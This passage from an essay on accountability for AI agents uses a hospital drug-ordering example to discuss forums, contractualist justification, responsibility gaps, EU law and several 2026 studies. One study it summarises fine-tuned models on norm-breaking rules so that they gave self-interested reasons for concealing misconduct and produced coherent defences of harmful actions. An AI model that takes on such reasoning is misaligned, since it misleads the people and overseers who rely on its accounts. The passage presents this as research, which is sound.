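The forum can be a manager, a court, an audit office or a journalist, so it doesn't have to be the actor's employer. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because forums can also reward good conduct, and because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still obtain redress. The forum need not impose any consequences, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

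This definition is narrower than everyday usage. If the hospital publishes its agent's logs, it is transparent, but no particular person has to examine them or act on what they contain. If it consults a panel of patients before deploying the agent, it gives them a say in a future decision, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, in *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, describe Jonathan Fox's distinction between "soft" accountability, in which someone can demand answers, and "hard" accountability, in which consequences can also follow. Only hard accountability meets Bovens's definition.

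An action can be justified even if nobody is accountable for it. Suppose the agent has authority to release a drug with a loss of 20, the skin test is negative, and a good search finds no defeater. The agent releases the order, and the patient turns out to be one of the 20 in 875 who are allergic despite a negative test. The evidence justified the release. But when the patient asks why it happened, the hospital refers her to the software company, the company replies that the hospital chose the settings, and the ward doctor says she never saw the order.

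Someone can also be fully accountable for an unjustified action, and giving a complete account of it does not justify it afterwards. Suppose the agent ignores a note of an earlier severe reaction and releases the drug when the probability that the patient is not allergic is 0.59, below the required 0.952. The chief pharmacist, who agreed to answer for the agent, takes the records to the hospital's safety committee. She answers every question and admits that nothing justified the release, and the committee withdraws the agent's authority.

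### Reasons owed to the people affected

The safety committee may protect the patient, but she isn't a member of it. Several moral and political philosophers think the people an action affects are themselves owed a justification.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles that no one could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only because of what it would mean for individuals, so small benefits to many people can't be added together to outweigh a grave harm to one. In his example, Jones is trapped in great pain under equipment in a television station's transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

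This reasoning can conflict with the rule of expected value. Suppose the agent releases a drug to all 875 patients who test negative for an allergy to it. The 855 without the allergy gain 1 unit each and the 20 with it lose 20 units each, for a total gain of 455. But an allergic patient's complaint about releasing the drug is 20 times as strong as any other patient's complaint about withholding it. If we compare how individuals end up, she could apparently reject the policy. If we compare their prospects instead, each patient who tests negative has an expected gain of 0.52 units, so nobody has grounds to reject the policy.

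Philosophers in this tradition, called contractualists, disagree about whether to compare people's prospects or their outcomes. Johann Frick defends comparing prospects. Comparing outcomes seems to rule out any mildly useful treatment with a rare but serious side effect, which is hard to accept. But comparing prospects might allow the broadcast to continue if everyone, including Jones, had a small enough chance of being the person trapped.

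Rainer Forst's *The Right to Justification* gives the affected person a more active role. Forst holds that everyone has a basic right to demand reasons for the norms and arrangements they are subject to. These reasons must be *reciprocal*, so nobody may claim what they deny to others or assume that others share their values. They must also be *general*, so nobody may exclude an affected person's objections. On this view, the patient has a grievance because everyone referred them to someone else, even though the release was justified.

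Jürgen Habermas distinguishes *monological* justification, which someone works out alone and addresses to nobody in particular, from justification addressed to the people affected, who can contest it (summarised in Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026, *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*). A doctor can apply Scanlon's test by imagining what a patient might object to, but Habermas wants her to actually discuss the action with the patient.

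These ideas have influenced proposals for *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate goals or values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling develop this view in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), arguing that the principles for AI systems should come from a fair process and be publicly justifiable. A system that does what its user intends could fail this standard, because its actions also affect people who gave it no instructions.

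An AI system can't convene everyone affected before each decision. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) therefore proposes that the system should approximate the agreement people would reach through a fair process, using more computation when it needs more accuracy. The hospital's agent might follow a standing rule for routine orders and model the patient's and doctor's objections only in unusual cases. Henselmans and colleagues call this a "soft" version of Habermas's programme because the system anticipates objections instead of hearing them.

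Simulated objections may be inaccurate. Suppose 8 in 100 patients would object to penicillin, and the agent predicts 6 of these objections but also attributes objections to 4 patients who have none. It would then override two patients' objections and withhold the drug from four who would have accepted it. A patient may also object for a reason that is not in any record, such as her mother's death after a similar treatment. Henselmans and colleagues cite Flechtner's finding that simulations by current language models do not yet meet standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

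Even a perfect simulation of a patient would not replace asking the patient. A surgeon who knows for certain that you would consent to an operation should still ask you if she can, because the decision is yours. In a simulation, the system also decides when it has answered an objection, whereas a real patient can reject the answer. So a simulated patient can't serve as a forum in Bovens's sense. Simulation can still improve decisions, particularly when there is no time to ask, and Henselmans and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out real discussion.

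### Who answers when an AI system acts

When the hospital's agent releases an order, the agent seems the natural candidate for the actor. Cranefield and colleagues argue that a software agent in this role must recognise what others expect of it, keep enough information about its past reasoning to answer questions later, and be able to sustain a dialogue in which someone challenges its beliefs, plans and values. It must also be able to change how it reasons as a result. If its actions affect people, it must consider how important different human values are to them.

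A future version of the agent might do all this, but it is hard to see how it could face consequences as a person or company does. Cranefield and colleagues expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals when failure may bring a sanction. The hospital can also retrain the agent or switch it off, which would protect later patients. But the agent has no money to compensate the patient it harmed, and an apology from it may mean little to her.

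In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) suggest treating an AI system as a *proxy actor*. Auditors would examine the system's reasons as they would an actor's account, without assuming that it has moral or legal standing. People or organisations must still answer for what the system did.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody can. His argument for a *responsibility gap*, with the fourth step made explicit, is roughly this:

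1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires them to be able to predict its behaviour and to influence it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which neither its developers nor its users can fully predict or control.
3. So there are some actions of the machine for which neither its developers nor its users are responsible.
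4. The machine isn't responsible for them either.
5. So nobody is responsible for these actions.

The first premise is plausible if "responsible" means "to blame", but much less plausible if it means "answerable". Product liability law can require a manufacturer to pay for the harm from a defect even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The hospital can likewise agree in advance to explain every release and to compensate patients whom the agent harms. It also has more control than the second premise suggests. It can predict that about 20 of the 875 patients are allergic, though not which ones, and it decides whether a policy with that result is acceptable.

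Accountability requires each party to know beforehand what it will answer for. Cranefield and colleagues describe a scheme by Baldoni and colleagues for groups of software agents, in which an agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted and may first state what it needs to achieve them. An agent that asks for too little is still accountable if the organisation agrees to its request and the goal proves impossible, because by stating what it needed, the agent declared the goal achievable.

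The same rule would suit a contract between the hospital and the software company. Suppose the company accepts the goal that no more than 3% of the patients the agent gives penicillin to will be allergic, provided the hospital supplies complete medication records. If the hospital leaves records out, it answers for the resulting failures, but the company answers for them if it forgot to ask for the records.

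This reply to Matthias has three serious difficulties. The first is that the person an organisation names to answer for the agent may have no real influence over it. A doctor who must approve 1,000 of the agent's orders in an eight-hour shift has less than 30 seconds for each. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame for a system they hardly control. Whoever answers for the agent should have the time to review its work and the power to change or stop it.

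The second problem is that compensation may not satisfy people who want to see someone who deserves it punished. John Danaher calls this a *retribution gap*, and assigning accountability in advance doesn't close it. The gap may be a reason to expect less from punishment rather than to find a scapegoat. The third problem is that a learning system may fail in a way that no contract covers. The contract should therefore name a party who is accountable by default. For a hospital's own patients, the obvious party is the hospital, because it chose to use the agent on them.

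Answering for an agent can also involve many people. Nguyen and colleagues think accountability for a model's behaviour is spread across those who select its data, those who fine-tune it and those who configure it for use. That describes the causes well, but a patient who has to approach each group separately may get no answer from any of them. Cranefield and colleagues mention a management tool that avoids this, the RACI matrix, in which several people can be responsible for carrying out a task but exactly one is accountable for it. The hospital could answer to the patient and then hold the company accountable for the company's part.

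### Testing whether a decision can be defended

Three papers from 2026 try to make parts of accountability measurable. Henselmans and colleagues test whether language models can defend their verdicts on moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer:

1. A model gives a verdict on a dilemma. The researchers collect its reasoning before the verdict and its justification afterwards.
2. A judge, itself a language model, identifies the type of argument in each text and lists the questions that such an argument invites. For the argument "the patient has an infection, so release penicillin", one question would be whether another drug would work as well.
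3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score whether the premises are reasonable, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether they give enough support for it. They also score the defence as a whole.

A model can therefore do well with either verdict if its defence is good. The study used nine models and 200 dilemmas, which gave 6,778 scored defences after some exclusions. The judges agreed on whether a defence failed at least one criterion in 89.6% of cases, and people settled the rest. Seven models failed in 1% to 13% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 55% and Llama 3.3 in 51%. Some of Llama's failures may be artefacts, because it often did not follow the required answer format.

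Most failures came from models that weakened their claims under questioning. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned the original argument in only 2.1% of defences. They also defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than the justification they wrote for readers, and the two used different types of argument in at least a fifth of dilemmas. The difference in how well they were defended may be partly due to the method, since a model defending its reasoning could also see its justification, but a model defending its justification could not see its reasoning. For two models, the "reasoning" was only the provider's summary.

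The main limitation is that nobody affected takes part. Suppose a patient tells the agent that she took antihistamines, and it admits that her negative test means less than it claimed. That concession is a good answer to her, but it might lower the agent's score. Henselmans and colleagues recognise that their method can't distinguish a warranted concession from an evasive one, and they call for tests with affected parties present. They see the current version partly as a way to filter out defences that contradict themselves or rest on false premises, but passing it doesn't show that a verdict is right.

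*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) takes a more formal approach. It describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials, and defines an accountable decision-maker as one that returns four things. Here is how they might look for a drug order:

| Part | In the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the order |
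| Trace, or how the decision follows from the inputs | The test was negative, no reaction is on record, and the policy permits release in these circumstances |
| Assumptions, or values that neither the record nor the policy supplies | The patient had not taken antihistamines |
| Pivotal conditions, or what would reverse the decision | A positive test |

VERDICT uses a language model to translate the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical formulas. A *solver*, a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together, then derives the decision. A related program finds a smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision, but other changes may reverse it too. In the example, a recorded reaction might also reverse the decision, but the system could report only the positive test.

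This definition leads to a test called *self-faithfulness*, in which changing the pivotal conditions should change the decision. VERDICT passes 100% of the time by construction, because this property is a theorem about its formulas. When researchers rewrote patients' records to remove the stated reasons for rejection, systems that decide in ordinary language reversed their decisions in only 27% to 65% of the cases that passed an automated check. These figures are approximate, because a clinician who audited a sample judged only about 80% of the rewritten records valid. The test also covered only changes from ineligible to eligible.

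On one set of 552 patient-trial pairs, VERDICT's decisions matched the reference labels 90.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the best rival using the same model. A clinician preferred its rationales to one rival's in 13 of 16 cases and to another's in 11 of 16, with most of the rest tied. But the patient records were synthetic and the samples were small.

The solver guarantees only that the decision follows from the formulas, and the formulas may misrepresent the record. On a second set of 363 pairs, VERDICT's decisions differed from the official judgement 59 times. Ten of these came from translation errors and 31 from how the system filled in missing information.

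If neither the record nor the policy settles a condition, VERDICT assumes whatever would make the patient eligible for a trial and lists the assumption. That is reasonable for suggesting trials that a clinician will check later. Missing information would be a bigger problem for drug orders, because an agent that used the same method could release penicillin by assuming that the patient has never reacted to it. Showing a reviewer that assumption wouldn't justify the release.

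The definition also includes no forum or consequences, so a decision can be "accountable" in this sense even when nobody is accountable for it in Bovens's sense. VERDICT produces an account that someone could use, but the hospital must still decide who has to present it and to whom.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how easily people can change the account a model gives. They fine-tuned three small open models on short moral rules about fairness and cheating. One copy of each model learned rules from an existing dataset, and another learned norm-breaking versions of those rules written by GPT-5-mini. The models then faced 100 dilemmas about whether to reveal or conceal something, such as favouritism in hiring. Some received a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) that favoured following or breaking norms.

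Without such a prompt, human coders classified 85% of the reasons given by the norm-breaking version of LLaMA as self-interested, such as protecting a reputation. A prompt in favour of honesty and fairness reduced this to zero, while a prompt in favour of breaking norms produced 85% self-interested reasons even in the original LLaMA. These percentages are rough because the coders read only about 20 responses per condition. The effect of fine-tuning also varied between models. About 70% of the reasons given by the norm-breaking Qwen were still moral, and Pixtral often produced incoherent text.

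In a larger test of 1,819 items, a judge model rated 63% of the norm-breaking LLaMA's responses as incorrect but internally consistent. The exact figure is doubtful, since two judge models agreed only weakly about consistency. Still, the result shows why a forum can't rely on coherence. A coherent defence of a harmful action is harder to recognise as flawed than a vague or contradictory one, and it may persuade people to accept the harm.

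Nguyen and colleagues think stated reasons can serve as testimony even if they don't reveal the process behind the action, because they help auditors trace behaviour to training data and prompts. Their evidence is promising but mixed. The frequencies of chosen keywords in the training data correlated strongly with their frequencies in the models' outputs (0.76 to 0.90), but the two sets of training data also differed in length and vocabulary, so style may explain some of the effect. The effect of the prompts is clearer. A forum that questions the hospital's agent should also ask for its system prompt and find out who wrote it.

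### What the law gives the person affected

European Union law gives people some rights to an account of an automated decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, a person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The rules for health data are stricter and generally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

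A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone else make the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A hospital might face a similar argument if a doctor almost always approved its AI agent's recommendations.

Article 15 of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula isn't enough. It also suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling the customer how far different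 data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation is close to VERDICT's pivotal conditions.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that a person or organisation makes on the basis of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone has this right if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, so April could use it to ask why she wasn't among the three best applicants. It wouldn't apply to the hospital's agent if the agent were high-risk only as a medical device, because medical devices fall under another annex.

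Under the original Act, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties, but it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before the later dates.

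These rights mostly entitle people to explanations. April might learn that the system ranked her low because it expected her to leave soon, but neither Article 15 nor Article 86 requires the company to show that this is a fair reason to reject her. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that people also need justifications, which they define as descriptions of the norms and values behind a system's use. They suggest presenting arguments on both sides and inviting people to challenge them. A justification in this sense is weaker than a practical justification, because a company can describe its values accurately and still have bad ones.

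The right to contest a decision comes closer to a right to justification, since a reviewer who only repeats how the system works hasn't answered the complaint. Other laws sometimes require a justification directly. Under EU discrimination law, if April establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the company must prove that it did not discriminate. If an apparently neutral rule puts people of her ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, the company must show that the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

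Kolářová and Schmude also warn against leaving the people affected by a system to check it. Each allergic patient who received penicillin knows about only one order. Somebody has to compare many orders or test the agent directly to discover that it relies on the admission form, and the hospital or a regulator is far better placed to do that.
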